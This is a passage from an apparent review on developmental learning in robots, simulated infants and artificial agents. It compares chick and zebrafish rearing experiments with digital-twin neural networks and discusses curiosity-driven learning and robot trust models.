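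The researchers tracked this change inside one robot's network. Halfway through training, the network represented "watch magenta pillar" much like every other "watch" command, because it had learned a rule that worked in almost every case. By the end, this command was grouped with the commands to go near things. Not all the robots got that far, and their final success rate on the two exceptions averaged 51 per cent, ranging from 5 to 90.

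The U shape came from learning a rule that had exceptions, and it probably does not require a body. Tinker and colleagues point out that simpler networks had shown it decades earlier when learning English past tenses, without any robot. Their experiment did not vary curiosity or compare robots that acted with robots that watched.

The robots without curiosity also chose their own movements. The study therefore compares two reasons for acting, so its main result cannot show whether a learner has to act at all. The setting was also tiny, with two objects at a time and commands that always had the same form. The researchers acknowledge that learning over 60,000 trials is slow, and that infants come to language after months of moving, handling things and dealing with people.

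### What simulated infants learn from their own bodies

A learner's own body is harder to learn about by watching. Zarifis and colleagues trained Baby Sophia in BabyBench, a set of tests for infant behaviour that uses MIMo, the simulated infant of López and colleagues. The infant first moved at random for 10,000 steps. To learn what its hands looked like, a program then searched the images for patches whose movement matched the signals from the joints. Cog had found its arm in much the same way. Without the joint signals, nothing in the images would distinguish the infant's own hand from somebody else's.

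The infant then learned to explore its skin, which has 17,175 touch sensors. The program grouped the sensors into body parts and gave five points for the first touch of a part and one point for the first touch in each later session. Repeated touches earned less and less, and after about ten the program began to deduct points. In the final tests the infant touched 32 of 34 body parts. It had started from one fixed posture in the first half of its training and from random postures in the second half. Infants that always started from the fixed posture touched 26 parts, and those that always started from random postures touched 24.

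The infant did less well at watching its hands. It kept its left hand in view of both eyes at least 98 per cent of the time, but almost never looked at its right. Seeing one hand with both eyes earned half a point per step, and seeing both hands with both eyes earned two points. The steady half point was enough to keep the infant watching its left hand, and Zarifis and colleagues say that its random movements were too small for it to find anything better. A reward for learning progress would have shrunk as the left hand became familiar.

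The program contained a list of body parts, a hand detector and a value for each discovery, so its designers had decided in advance what was worth discovering, although Zarifis and colleagues describe its signals as purely curiosity-based. The infant learned how to move to make those discoveries.

A learner's strength also affects what it can find out by moving. In *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model*, Philipp, López and Triesch (2026) trained MIMo to roll from its back onto its front in bodies aged one, three, six and nine months. They trained 18 learners at each of the younger ages and 36 at nine months, all with the same learning program and the same amount of practice, equivalent to just under three hours. The older the body, the larger the share of learners that succeeded and the faster they rolled.

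An older body is both bigger and stronger, so the researchers then tested the trained learners in bodies that combined the size of one age with the strength of another. Few learners succeeded at any size when they had the strength of a one-month-old, and size made little difference when they had the strength of a six- or nine-month-old. The learners were limited by their strength, and better learning or a better room would not have removed that limit.

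These learners were driven by rewards rather than curiosity, earning a large reward for rolling over and smaller ones for getting closer to doing so. They also rolled about six times as fast as real infants. The result is still useful here because the experiment changed only the body and kept the learning program and the practice the same.

A growing body also changes what reaches the learner's senses. An infant that can roll onto its front and lift its head sees the room from a new angle, and one that can crawl reaches toys that somebody previously had to bring. Even a small eye movement matters. López and colleagues gave MIMo sharper vision at the centre of its gaze than at the edge, as people have, so it sees in detail only what it looks at. A weak infant and a strong one in the same room will therefore have different experiences, even if they have identical toys.

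### What a learner can pick up by watching

A learner can learn from prediction error without having caused what it sees. A network that watches recordings of rolling balls can learn that balls keep rolling, whoever pushed them. The kittens that watched toy cars learned enough about depth to pass the cliff test. Cai and colleagues trained networks on video, some of it from a child's head camera, and the networks learned features useful for recognising objects and judging depth without ever moving anything. Head-camera footage does depend partly on action, because the view shifts as the child moves. But the network needed only the footage, much as the riding kitten received a view produced by another kitten's walking.

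A learner that only watches may be unable to tell what causes what. Suppose a network sees 100 recordings in which a clock chimes, a person presses a button at the same moment, and a lamp comes on. It can predict the lamp perfectly from the chime, the button, or a combination of the two, so its prediction error can't show which one turns on the lamp. A robot could find out by pressing the button without the chime, but the network could also find out by watching one more recording in which someone else did so.

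Acting helps here because the learner can produce the example it lacks. A passive learner needs a dataset varied enough to contain that example already, which may require far more data. This also fits the Okinawa result, in which robots without curiosity nearly caught up with curious ones after twice as much training.

Some knowledge does seem to require movement, because it concerns the learner's own body. In another experiment with kittens, Held's group let each kitten see its paws with only one eye. The kitten could later guide its paw accurately with that eye but not with the other, although both eyes had seen plenty of other things. A learner has to link its movements with their results to know how far to reach, which part of its view is its own hand, or how to turn when a prism shifts what it sees.

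Even then, a machine may not have to choose the movements. Nagai and colleagues' gaze-following robot learned from recordings that included the correct head movements. A program can give a network the commands sent to a robot's joints along with the camera images, which no experimenter can do for a kitten. So a machine may need a record of the right body moving, rather than the freedom to decide how it moves.

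A robot version of the carousel could test this. One curious Okinawa robot would explore freely, and an identical robot would train only on recordings of what the first one sensed and did. If both then obeyed new commands equally well, curiosity would have mattered only for the data it collected. Unlike the first robot, the second would never have seen the results of its own mistakes, so a slight steering error could put it in a position the recordings don't cover. To separate this problem from what the robot had learned about words and objects, the experimenter should also test how well each robot predicts what happens next in the same unfamiliar recordings.

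## How much does the environment decide, and how much the learner's design?

Most of the experiments so far changed a learner's surroundings, or what it did in them, and kept its design the same. Other experiments test how much the design matters by giving very different learners the same surroundings. Some of the closest comparisons of this kind are between newborn chicks and machines.

### A chick with one object in its world

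In controlled rearing, the experimenter decides everything an animal experiences from the start. Few laboratory animals can be raised this way. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that young primates, rodents and pigeons need a parent, and that life with a parent could shape how they see. Chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent.

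Justin Wood, now at Indiana University, hatches chicks in darkness and uses night-vision goggles to move each one into its own white plastic box, 66 by 42 centimetres, with a monitor at each end. The only object the chick ever sees is a shape on one of the screens. Chicks imprint on, or become attached to, the first conspicuous thing they meet, normally their mother. In the box they imprint on the shape and try to stay near it, so Wood can find out what they recognise without training them.

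*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 35 chicks that Wood published in 2013. In the first week, each chick saw an object rock back and forth through 60 degrees, so the chick never saw most of its sides. In the second week, for 20 minutes of every hour, one screen showed that object and the other showed an unfamiliar one. Wood showed the familiar object from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new.

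The test was hard because the unfamiliar object had the same size and colour as the chick's own object and appeared at the angle from which the chick had always seen that object. On most trials, the unfamiliar object therefore matched what the chick had seen before more closely, pixel by pixel. Pak and colleagues, who analysed what seem to be 23 of these chicks, report that 87 per cent still recognised their object, an ability psychologists call view-invariant recognition.

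### The same upbringing for a virtual chick

In a digital twin experiment, researchers raise an artificial agent in a virtual copy of an animal's rearing environment and give the agent and the animal the same test. Pak and colleagues built Wood's chamber in a video game engine and raised a total of 312 curious agents there across Wood's four rearing conditions. They called the comparison a newborn embodied Turing test, which a machine passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the newborn animal's.

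The agents did much worse than the chicks. Every chick had imprinted, and spent between 72 and 97 per cent of its time by its object when the other screen was blank, but only 37 per cent of the agents developed a similar attachment. Only 5 per cent recognised the object from new angles, while 21 per cent preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like the view they had been raised with.

Even the 5 per cent may be too high. Pak and colleagues counted a chick as successful if chance would produce its result less than one time in twenty. If they applied the same standard to the agents, a few with no ability would have passed by luck.

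The agents also had less reason than the chicks to choose the familiar object. A chick imprints on one particular object, whereas the agents' training rewarded novelty, and in a white room a moving shape is the most novel thing. An agent could therefore fail this test because it had never learned to prefer one object over the other, even if its network could distinguish them.

### When an object always comes with the same background

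In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) removed that difficulty. They gave their agents a reward equal to the share of the view that the object filled, so that the agents would approach it as an imprinted chick does. They compared the agents with 35 chicks on a different task, separating an object from its background.

For five days, each chick saw one object turning in front of one background picture. The chicks were then tested with the familiar object and a new one, shown on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds in every combination. They reliably chose the familiar object, whatever the background.

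Garimella and colleagues raised 30 agents of each of six designs. Some had larger visual networks, some had a short-term memory, and some trained ten times as long. Nearly all learned to approach the object, but none recognised it independently of the background. The basic agents chose at random when both objects stood in front of the same background, so they had apparently imprinted on the background and learned little about the object.

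During the agents' upbringing, the object and the picture always appeared together, so an agent received the same reward for approaching either one. The chicks had the same ambiguous evidence and still picked out the object, so they must already have had something that resolved the ambiguity. Garimella and colleagues think it was a tendency to group whatever moves together, which young infants also use. The designers of the robot Cog had programmed a similar rule into it.

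The researchers tried to supply some of this by giving one group of agents a filter that passed on only changes in brightness. For an observer standing still, the filter removes the background and leaves the moving object. But the whole picture changes when an agent walks or tilts its head, which may be why the filter did not help.

Garimella and colleagues also gave agents visual networks that other laboratories had trained on very large image collections, including Segment Anything, which outlines objects in photographs. Parts of these networks separated the object from the background, but the agents still failed. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents failed because they never learned which features to use, not because useful features were hard to find.

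### Networks that learned from the chamber's images

The machines that did succeed did not select their own training images. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) used a program to move a camera around the virtual chamber and record 80,000 images for each of Wood's four rearing conditions. They used the images to train vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Unlike the convolutional networks common in image recognition, transformers have no built-in assumption that neighbouring parts of a picture belong together.

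The networks learned from time. Like Cai and colleagues' staged networks, they had to describe neighbouring images alike, in this case images recorded a tenth of a second apart. Write $z_t$ for its description of image $t$, and $s$ for how similar two descriptions are. For each image, training reduces

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t+1})/\tau} + e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{s(z_t,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

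where $\tau$ is a constant and the sum covers the other images in the batch. The value falls when the next two images get more similar descriptions and the rest get less similar ones. As the object rocks and the camera moves, a network that succeeds at this has to ignore small changes of angle, distance and position.

The researchers froze the networks and trained a simple readout to name the object from each network's description. The readout learned from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles and was tested on the remaining one. Transformers of every size did as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest scored lower than the rest. In 2024 experiments, Pandey and colleagues found that networks that learned from time also tended to do well or badly on the same angles as the chicks, which suggests some similarity in what they had learned.

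But the researchers trained the readout on labelled pictures of both objects, including the one unfamiliar to the chicks, which was help the chicks did not have. When it learned from pictures from only one range of angles, it did worse, though still better than chance.

Pandey and colleagues also devised a test without labels. They trained a network to rebuild pictures of the familiar object from its own descriptions, then checked whether it made larger errors on the new object. It usually did, and the difference was small but far too consistent to be chance. A rough calculation from the published statistics, assuming the errors follow bell curves, suggests that in the best case the familiar object would have the smaller error in about 57 of every 100 pairs of images. A chick has 20 minutes to look and could combine many glimpses, so it might do much better even if each glimpse gave equally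 weak evidence. Even so, the claim that these networks match chicks depends heavily on the labelled readout.

Whether the networks needed less data than the chicks had depends on whether repeated images are counted. Pandey and colleagues estimate that 80,000 images correspond to about four hours of a chick's life, allowing for sleep, and that a chick takes in about three million in its first week. But the networks went through their 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of eight million presentations.

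| | Pak and colleagues | Garimella and colleagues | Pandey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the movements | The agent | The agent | A fixed program |
| What drove learning | Reward for novelty | Reward for a large view of the object | Similarity of successive images |
| What the test measured | Where the agent stood | Where the agent stood | Answers of a labelled readout |
| What was new in the test | Angle | Background and angle | Angle |
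| Result | 5 per cent succeeded | None succeeded | About as good as chicks |

Too much differs between the columns to attribute the results to one cause. Pak and colleagues suspect the cause lies in the parts of their agents that handle memory, decisions and action, since networks like the agents' visual system can learn suitable features in the same chamber. A result from Garimella and colleagues supports this. They trained visual networks on images recorded in the chicks' chambers before putting them into agents, and the agents still relied on the background. The images in a bare chamber evidently contain enough to learn what an object looks like from many sides, but using that to behave like a newborn takes something more, which the machines did not get from the chamber.

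### Chicks whose objects teleported

These experiments leave open whether the chicks were learning quickly or already knew something about objects. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against the view that the environment decides what a learner comes to know. One co-author is Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist known for arguing that infants have innate systems for tracking objects.

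Eight chicks spent their first four days with a single red shape that moved around a virtual room and never passed behind anything. The researchers fed them grain in transparent troughs, because a heap of grain has no fixed shape and does not behave like an object. From the fifth day, whenever a chick walked up to its shape, two screens rose from the virtual floor and the shape went behind one of them. It stayed hidden for two minutes while a camera tracked the chick. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time by the screen hiding the shape than by the other screen.

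In a harder version, one screen slid to the middle of the room, covered the shape, and slid back with the shape still behind it. A chick that went to where the shape had vanished would have gone to the middle. Seven of the eight chicks preferred the correct screen. They could have been following a cruder rule, such as going to whichever screen had covered the shape, but nothing in their experience had taught them that rule either.

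The second experiment gave some chicks evidence against object permanence. For four days, another eight chicks watched their shape go behind one of two screens, which dropped up to 20 seconds later. Four chicks always saw the shape reappear where it had gone, while the other four always saw it reappear behind the opposite screen. Each chick saw thousands of these events without an exception, so the shape's location was fully predictable in both groups.

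In the test, the screens stayed up. The chicks from the teleporting world went to the screen the shape had gone behind, just like the others. All eight chicks did this consistently over many trials. Four chicks per world is a small sample, though, and Wood and colleagues note that animals that mature more slowly might be more flexible.

A simple model shows how stubborn this is. Suppose a chick begins as if it had already seen an object reappear from the same screen $a$ times and from the opposite screen $b$ times. After $n$ teleportations, its estimated probability that the object is behind the same screen is

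$$\frac{a}{a + b + n}$$

A chick that started with an open mind ($a = b = 1$) would put the probability of the same screen at about 0.03 per cent after 3,000 teleportations. For a chick to keep favouring that screen, $a$ would have to exceed $b + 3{,}000$. Either the chicks hatched with an expectation as strong as thousands of observations, or the part of the brain that decides where to walk did not treat the teleportations as evidence.

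The test recorded only where the chicks stood, so a chick might have learned that its shape teleports without using that knowledge to decide where to go. Infants can likewise look surprised at an event and still search in the wrong place. Measuring a chick's surprise when a screen dropped would help to show whether it had learned this.

Upbringing can still damage object permanence. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened to chicks raised with an object that moved jerkily in plain view. Recognition depends on experience too. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks recognised an object with solid surfaces but not a line drawing of it, even when they had grown up with the drawing.

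Chicks also don't show a complete grasp of hidden objects. The review *Thinking chickens* describes experiments in which chicks could not easily predict where a rolling ball would end up behind a screen. They do better when a social partner is hidden instead, so a poor score may reflect a lack of interest as well as a lack of knowledge.

### Knowledge from the genes or from activity in the egg

One interpretation is that evolution supplied the expectation that hidden objects persist. *Origins of Knowledge*, a 2015 review of animals that are mobile soon after birth, points out that human infants cannot settle the matter because they are a few months old when they pass a test and could have learned quickly by then. The eight chicks that had never seen anything hidden had no such opportunity after hatching.

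The chicks did have time to learn before hatching, though, because a chick's brain is already active inside the egg. Waves of activity sweep across the retina before any light reaches it. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as the image of an object would. Developing brains also have a learning rule like the simulated foetus's, which depends on the order in which neurons fire. With these waves and this rule, a general learner could come to expect continuous motion before it had seen anything. If a critical period then closed, later evidence would change little. Wood and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, although they call the part about critical periods speculation.

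In both accounts, the chick hatches with the expectation. The accounts differ on whether the genes specify it directly or the brain learns it from signals that the body produces. Altering the waves in the egg would help distinguish the two, because a learned expectation should change with the signals it was learned from. Pandey and colleagues suggest the first step of a machine version: training networks on simulated waves before showing them any pictures. An experimenter could then raise these networks in the natural and teleporting worlds.

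Wood has moved towards the second account. In 2013 he concluded that newborn brains contain machinery for recognising objects from any angle. In 2024 he and Pandey's team revised that conclusion, because networks with no such machinery could learn the task from the chamber's images. They now think a newborn brain contains a general system for learning from changes over time.

In the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge* (2025), Wood goes further. He compares a developing brain to a protein, which gets its shape by settling into a low-energy state rather than by following a blueprint in the genes. He proposes that brains settle in a similar way by reducing their prediction error, before and after birth, and calls them "space-time fitters". His evidence is that networks without innate knowledge came to recognise objects as chicks do, and that similar networks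 developed social behaviour in artificial fish.

The teleporting world is a difficult case for the simplest version of this idea. A blank learner that only reduced its prediction error should have learned to expect teleportation, which was as predictable as the alternative. The theory therefore holds only if the period before hatching explains most of the result, but the networks that matched the chicks had no such period.

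A short learning window might explain part of the pattern. Pandey and colleagues' networks linked images up to about 300 milliseconds apart. A visible jump falls within that window, whereas a hidden teleportation takes many seconds from disappearance to reappearance. A chick with a similar window would learn from jerky motion and miss the teleportations, which fits what the chicks did. But it would learn nothing about hidden objects in a normal world either, so its expectation about them would still have to come from another source.

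*Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* (2026) argues that brains can take on many functions, while retinas, ears, skin and muscles have a stable structure that filters what reaches the brain. On this account, the body generates activity before birth, produces experience after it, and organises what the eyes take in. Samantha Wood (2026), who runs digital twin experiments with Justin Wood, made the same case in a conference talk. This view departs less from innate knowledge than it may seem to, because evolution also built the retina. It attributes part of what evolution supplied to the body rather than the brain.

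Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, offers a different explanation of the chick results in *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* (2024). He divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that do not learn at all. He suggests that the chicks relied on the second kind, probably a region called the optic tectum, which turns an animal towards things worth looking at. It might keep a running estimate of where something desirable is, and shift that estimate along with any movement in view. The estimate would then follow the shape behind a screen, but it would also follow a screen that had covered the shape. Thousands of teleportations would make no difference, because the region would not learn from them.

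Byrnes says this is a hunch and that his post was quick and poorly researched. He cites rats that can still get around fairly well after surgeons have removed the whole cortex, which shows how much the older parts of a brain can do. The chicks that grew up with jerky motion are harder for his proposal to explain, since a fixed procedure should not depend on upbringing. But he allows the procedure some adjustable settings, and the chicks might have failed that test for another reason, such as a weaker attachment to an object that jumped about.

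### The same images, worth 29 points or 4

The contribution of design is easy to measure in a network, because researchers can test the network before it has learned anything. Pandey and colleagues did this in 2024 with convolutional networks of different depths. They attached the labelled readout to networks with random weights, then repeated the test after training the networks on images from the chamber.

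With an untrained 10-layer network, the readout named the right object 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. With an untrained 34-layer network, it was right 76 per cent of the time. Neither network had any experience, so the 34-layer network's lead came entirely from its structure. Training with SimCLR, which teaches a network to represent altered copies of the same image similarly, then added 29 points to the 10-layer network's score and only 4 to the 34-layer network's, which put the 10-layer network ahead by 89 per cent to 80.

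How much an environment teaches always depends on the kind of learner. The chamber made a difference of 29 points for one network and 4 for the other, although both used the same learning method. Similarly, the difference between a natural and a teleporting world had no measurable effect on where the chicks went, but it would reverse the predictions of a learner that started with no expectations and counted events.

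The design also influences how much chance matters. Pak and colleagues' agents developed widely varying habits even with the same curiosity formula and upbringing, while most of the chicks behaved alike. Pak and colleagues suggest that a reliable outcome may itself be a mark of biological development. If so, an upbringing that produces the same result in nearly every animal might produce it in only a few machines.

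Even the value of a rich environment depends on the learner. Pandey and colleagues trained 11 kinds of network both on images from the bare chamber and on the same number of images from cameras that adults wore during everyday activities. The everyday images were far more varied, but the chamber's images showed the object used in the test. Seven kinds of network did better with the everyday images, two did better with the chamber's, and two showed no clear difference. SimCLR did better with the chamber's images and autoencoders, which learn by compressing and rebuilding images, did better with the everyday ones, so laboratories that each tried only one of these would have reported opposite conclusions about which environment was better.

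## Do preferences and trust depend on the company a learner grows up in?

The chicks' attachment to a shape also depended on their surroundings, since each chick followed the shape Wood chose to show it first. He and his colleagues have since tried to raise machines that acquire preferences the same way, including preferences for companions. Other researchers have built robots that learn from experience whom to believe.

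### Zebrafish that grew up with another type

Zebrafish swim in groups called shoals and choose their companions partly by appearance. In 2004 the biologists Engeszer, Ryan and Parichy tested whether upbringing determines this choice, using ordinary striped zebrafish and a mutant type called nacre, which lacks the dark stripes. Engeszer could tell the two types apart by looking because zebrafish eggs are see-through, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Zebrafish choose adult companions based on experience as juveniles* (2004).

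*Learning and memory in zebrafish larvae*, a review, describes an experiment in which striped and nacre zebrafish grew up alone, with siblings of their own type, or with siblings of the other type. As adults, they could choose between the two types. Fish raised alone had no preference, while the others preferred the type they had grown up with, so a striped fish raised among nacre fish chose nacre company. The fish raised with the other type are the important group, because those that preferred their own type after growing up with it might have inherited the preference.

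The preference also lasted. *Mind the fish*, another review, reports that it did not reverse when the researchers changed the fish's company later on.

Whether a preference shows up can depend on the layout of the tank. Swaney, Ellwood and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity preferences in zebrafish (Danio rerio) depend on shoal proximity*, offered zebrafish a choice between familiar fish and strangers. The zebrafish chose the familiar fish when the two shoals were 30 centimetres apart, but showed no preference at 45 or 60 centimetres. Although this experiment tested preference for known individuals rather than for a type of fish, it is a reason not to read too much into one choice test.

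### Eight artificial fish in two cups

In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) ran a digital twin of the zebrafish experiment. Each artificial fish was a neural network in a virtual body with a forward-facing camera of 64 by 64 pixels. At each step it could swim ahead or stay where it was, and turn left, right or not at all. Four orange fish grew up together in one white virtual cup, and four blue fish grew up in another. They had a million steps of experience, and their only reward was a curiosity reward based on prediction error.

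The researchers then froze the weights and tested each fish in 1,000 trials, placing it midway between an orange shoal and a blue one. The fish in both shoals made the same swimming movements but stayed in place, so the shoals differed only in colour.

On average, the artificial fish spent 85.9 per cent of their time near the familiar colour, compared with about 62 per cent for the real zebrafish. But the average hides a wide split among the eight artificial fish, even though they had the same upbringing. Three spent only 55 to 63 per cent of their time near the familiar colour, so the other five must have averaged more than 99 per cent. All eight preferences were statistically significant, but with 1,000 trials per fish, even a slight preference would be.

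McGraw and colleagues call these differences personalities. The fish started from different random weights, and the researchers suspect that life in the group then gave each fish different opportunities to learn. If so, four fish from one cup do not count as four separate upbringings, because each was part of the others' environment. The 2023 experiment had only one cup per colour. The journal version, *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024), is more reassuring because it reports a preference for the familiar colour with all four curiosity formulas the researchers tried.

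Neither version describes fish raised with the other colour, which was the most informative group in the zebrafish experiment. The omission matters less here because a network with random weights has no inherited colour preference, and a fish whose camera faced forwards probably never saw its own body. If so, its own colour could affect it only by determining which companions it had. A blue fish raised among orange ones would almost certainly prefer orange, and the experiment would be easy to run. For the same reason, McGraw and colleagues' term "in-group" suggests more than the fish could have learned, since they had no way of knowing that they belonged to a group.

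In a second test, the researchers put all eight fish in the middle of one tank and measured the distances between them over 1,000 trials. The fish separated by colour, and in the 2023 version every fish stayed closer to its own colour than to the other. This shows that the individual preferences were enough to split a mixed group. The test is weaker evidence about any single fish, because the distance between two fish is the same for both. A fish that barely cared about colour would still score well if its three companions followed it.

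### How the attraction grew

The 2024 version also has an experiment on how sociability develops, without any choice of colour. The researchers raised 20 artificial fish together and saved their networks at 20 points during training, to compare with zebrafish observed over their first few weeks. Hinz and de Polavieja, who made those observations, had found that a simple rule described them. If a fish has $N_1$ others on one side and $N_2$ on the other, the probability that it turns towards the first side is

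$$P = p_s\,\frac{N_1}{N_1 + N_2} + (1 - p_s)\,\frac{1}{2}$$

where $p_s$ is the share of time the fish spends paying attention to others. During that time it heads for one of them at random, and otherwise it turns either way with equal probability. In zebrafish, $p_s$ rose from 0.01 at six days to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. A six-day-old fish with two others on its left and one on its right therefore turns left about half the time, and an adult does so about 59 per cent of the time.

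The artificial fish also started out nearly indifferent to one another, but they grew attracted to each other during training and ended up at least as sociable as adult zebrafish. McGraw and colleagues emphasise that they did not adjust the artificial fish to match the real ones.

The artificial fish did not match zebrafish exactly. When its companions are all on one side, a zebrafish is as likely to turn towards one fish as towards three, as the rule predicts, but the artificial fish turned more often towards three. They also tended to line up one behind another, whereas zebrafish swim side by side as well. McGraw and colleagues suggest that both kinds of fish were keeping their companions in view, but did so differently because a zebrafish has an eye on each side of its head and the artificial fish had one camera at the front.

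The artificial fish may have been more sociable than real zebrafish because they had no other needs. Real zebrafish also get hungry and have to avoid danger, and McGraw and colleagues expect that artificial fish with several needs would spend less time together.

### Is it company, or anything that moves?

To check that the preference came from companions, McGraw and colleagues raised some artificial fish alone. These fish showed little or no preference in either test. But they had never seen another fish, so the comparison cannot show whether the companions had to be fish or whether any moving orange object might have had the same effect.

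An earlier set of experiments suggests that an agent's preferences depend on what it grows up with. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) used curiosity-driven agents with bodies modelled on newborn birds. They raised each agent alone in a white chamber with a single object, which repeatedly chose a random action and performed it for ten steps. They then froze the agent's weights and let it choose between this object and one that differed only in colour or only in shape. The agents spent more time than chance by the object they had grown up with, whichever object it was. They had imprinted on it, much as a chick does, and had learned both its colour and its shape without a second object to compare it with.

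Lee and colleagues also raised agents in groups. They measured grouping as the average distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour, divided by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. A score of 1 means no grouping, and lower scores mean the agents stay together. In a landscape with grass and trees, ten agents raised together scored 0.40, while ten raised alone scored 1.19 and largely ignored one another. Untrained agents that moved at random scored about 0.96. There was only one group of each kind, but a difference this large would be hard to explain by an unlucky start.

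So company clearly changed how these agents behaved, although a randomly moving object could substitute for it. The change seems to have depended on something in the chamber continuing to move in ways the agent could not predict.

That may also explain why most of Pak and colleagues' virtual chicks, which were also driven by curiosity, never became attached to their object. The object rocked back and forth in the same way every six seconds, so a network could learn to predict it, and curiosity would then do little to keep the chick nearby. The two experiments differed in other ways, including network size, but size is probably not the explanation, because Lee and colleagues found grouping with small networks too. An experimenter could test the explanation by raising one set of agents with an object that repeats a fixed loop and another with an object that moves at random. If the explanation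 is right, the second set should become more attached.

### Rewarded for surprise, drawn to the familiar

It seems odd that rewarding a learner for surprise should make it prefer what is familiar. Wood has given two incompatible explanations of shoaling, and the algorithm supports only one of them.

The post on brain development for the International Congress of Infant Studies describes a young fish that at first bumps into others or drifts away. It gradually learns that it can predict its neighbours better by staying close and swimming in step with them. On this account, fish shoal because doing so reduces surprise.

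Each artificial fish, however, had two networks with opposite aims. The predictor learned to reduce its prediction error, while the policy chose the fish's movements and received that error as its reward. If swimming in step had made the neighbours more predictable, the policy would have lost reward. A fish that moved to avoid surprise would have done best by facing the wall of its white cup.

Wood's other account, which appears in both papers on the artificial fish and in the one with Lee, fits much better. The walls of the cup soon become predictable, but the other fish remain the most surprising things around because they keep turning and their habits change as they learn. The fish therefore continues to be rewarded for facing them, and its policy learns to swim towards orange patches in the camera image. The researchers then freeze the weights. During the test, nothing rewards the fish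 for surprise any more, but its policy still makes it swim towards orange. It has no such response to blue, so it prefers the familiar colour.

Experiments that varied the strength of the curiosity reward also suggest that the agents did not group to avoid surprise. When McGraw and colleagues cut the reward to a thousandth of its strength, the preference for the familiar colour mostly failed to develop. Lee and colleagues found grouping at two higher levels of curiosity and none at the lowest. If the agents had grouped to avoid surprise, weakening the reward for surprise should not have stopped them. These results are less decisive than they look, because a very weak reward may teach an agent too little about moving to get it anywhere. Lee's agents also received a small penalty for each movement, which did not shrink along with the curiosity reward, so the least curious ones may have learned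 mainly to save energy.

Seeking out surprises may give the predictor practice and so reduce its errors in the long run. That is not enough to defend the first account, because the policy is not rewarded when predictions improve, so the improvement does not explain why the fish swims towards its companions instead of the wall.

The two accounts would also lead to different results if the fish kept learning. A fish that had learned to avoid surprise should stay with its own colour, while one still rewarded for surprise should switch to the new colour as soon as its old companions became more predictable than the new ones. Both Lee and colleagues and McGraw and colleagues expect the second result, and say that the preference for the familiar requires a limited period of learning. Many animals have such a period, including chicks, which form their attachment shortly after hatching. In the artificial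 fish, the training program steadily lowered the learning rate to zero. The fish's loyalty to a colour therefore depends on when learning stopped as well as on the companions it grew up with.

It may also depend on a defect in the curiosity formula. Companions that move unpredictably may hold a fish's attention much as the white-noise television held the robot's. A fish rewarded for learning progress might have lost interest in its companions once it had learned all it could about them.

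### A robot that learns whom to believe

The company a learner keeps could also affect whether it accepts what others tell it. Vinanzi and colleagues (2019), in *Would a robot trust you?*, built a trust model for a humanoid robot and based their test on an experiment that the psychologist Vanderbilt ran with children.

In that experiment, 90 children aged three, four and five watched a video in which one adult looked for a sticker hidden in one of two boxes and another adult gave advice. A "helper" always pointed to the right box and a "tricker" always pointed to the wrong one. The same adviser then told the child where to look for a sticker, and the child decided whether to follow the advice. Only the five-year-olds distinguished helpers from trickers. The age depends on the task, since the review *Shall I Trust You?* cites a study in which four-year-olds already trusted someone more if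 that person had been accurate before. Perhaps understanding that a person means to mislead is harder than noticing that the person is often wrong.

The robot combined a probabilistic model of trust and theory of mind with an episodic memory. Theory of mind is the ability to understand that other people have their own beliefs and intentions. The episodic memory recorded particular events, such as who gave which advice and how it turned out. Vinanzi and colleagues report that the robot got the same results as the children.

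The trust robot's match with children is weak evidence about upbringing, because its designers intended it to answer like a child under five or one over five, depending on whether its theory of mind was immature or mature. The robot is better evidence that a machine can keep track of who is reliable and act on that information. The fish experiment is stronger evidence about upbringing, since its designers supplied only curiosity and let the behaviour develop.

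In *The collaborative mind*, a related robot works with simulated people and forms an opinion of each one, which can fall as low as −1. It stores its experience of each partner in a Bayesian network, a set of events linked by probabilities that it updates with each new episode. When its opinion falls below zero, the robot starts to distrust the partner and takes over more of the task. Its opinion of a partner who always acted wrongly started at 0.4, dropped to zero after a few bad episodes, and then sank towards −1.

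The robot's calculation is more elaborate than a simple tally, but a tally behaves much the same way. Let $g$ be the number of good episodes and $b$ the number of bad ones, and let

$$\text{opinion} = \frac{g - b}{g + b + 6}$$

With four good episodes and no bad ones, the opinion is 0.4. Four lies bring it to zero, and 100 lies bring it to about −0.87.

The designers made up the four good episodes at the start so that the robot would begin by trusting people. Its attitude to strangers therefore came from its design rather than its past. A robot with an episodic memory could instead start its record of a stranger with a sample of its dealings with other people. If it had grown up mostly among liars, three of the four sampled episodes might be lies. The tally would then start at −0.2, and the robot would distrust the stranger before they had said anything. A robot raised among honest people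 would start at 0.4 and believe the same stranger.

An experiment on that would be easy to design. Researchers would raise matched groups of robots with honest or dishonest informants, then introduce all of them to the same mix of honest and dishonest strangers. The most important thing to measure would be how long the robots' initial trust or distrust lasted. In the tally above, a robot from the dishonest group needs only two honest episodes to return to zero. If a robot needed hundreds, like the chicks that kept expecting their shape where it had disappeared, its upbringing would have had a more lasting effect than supplying a first guess.

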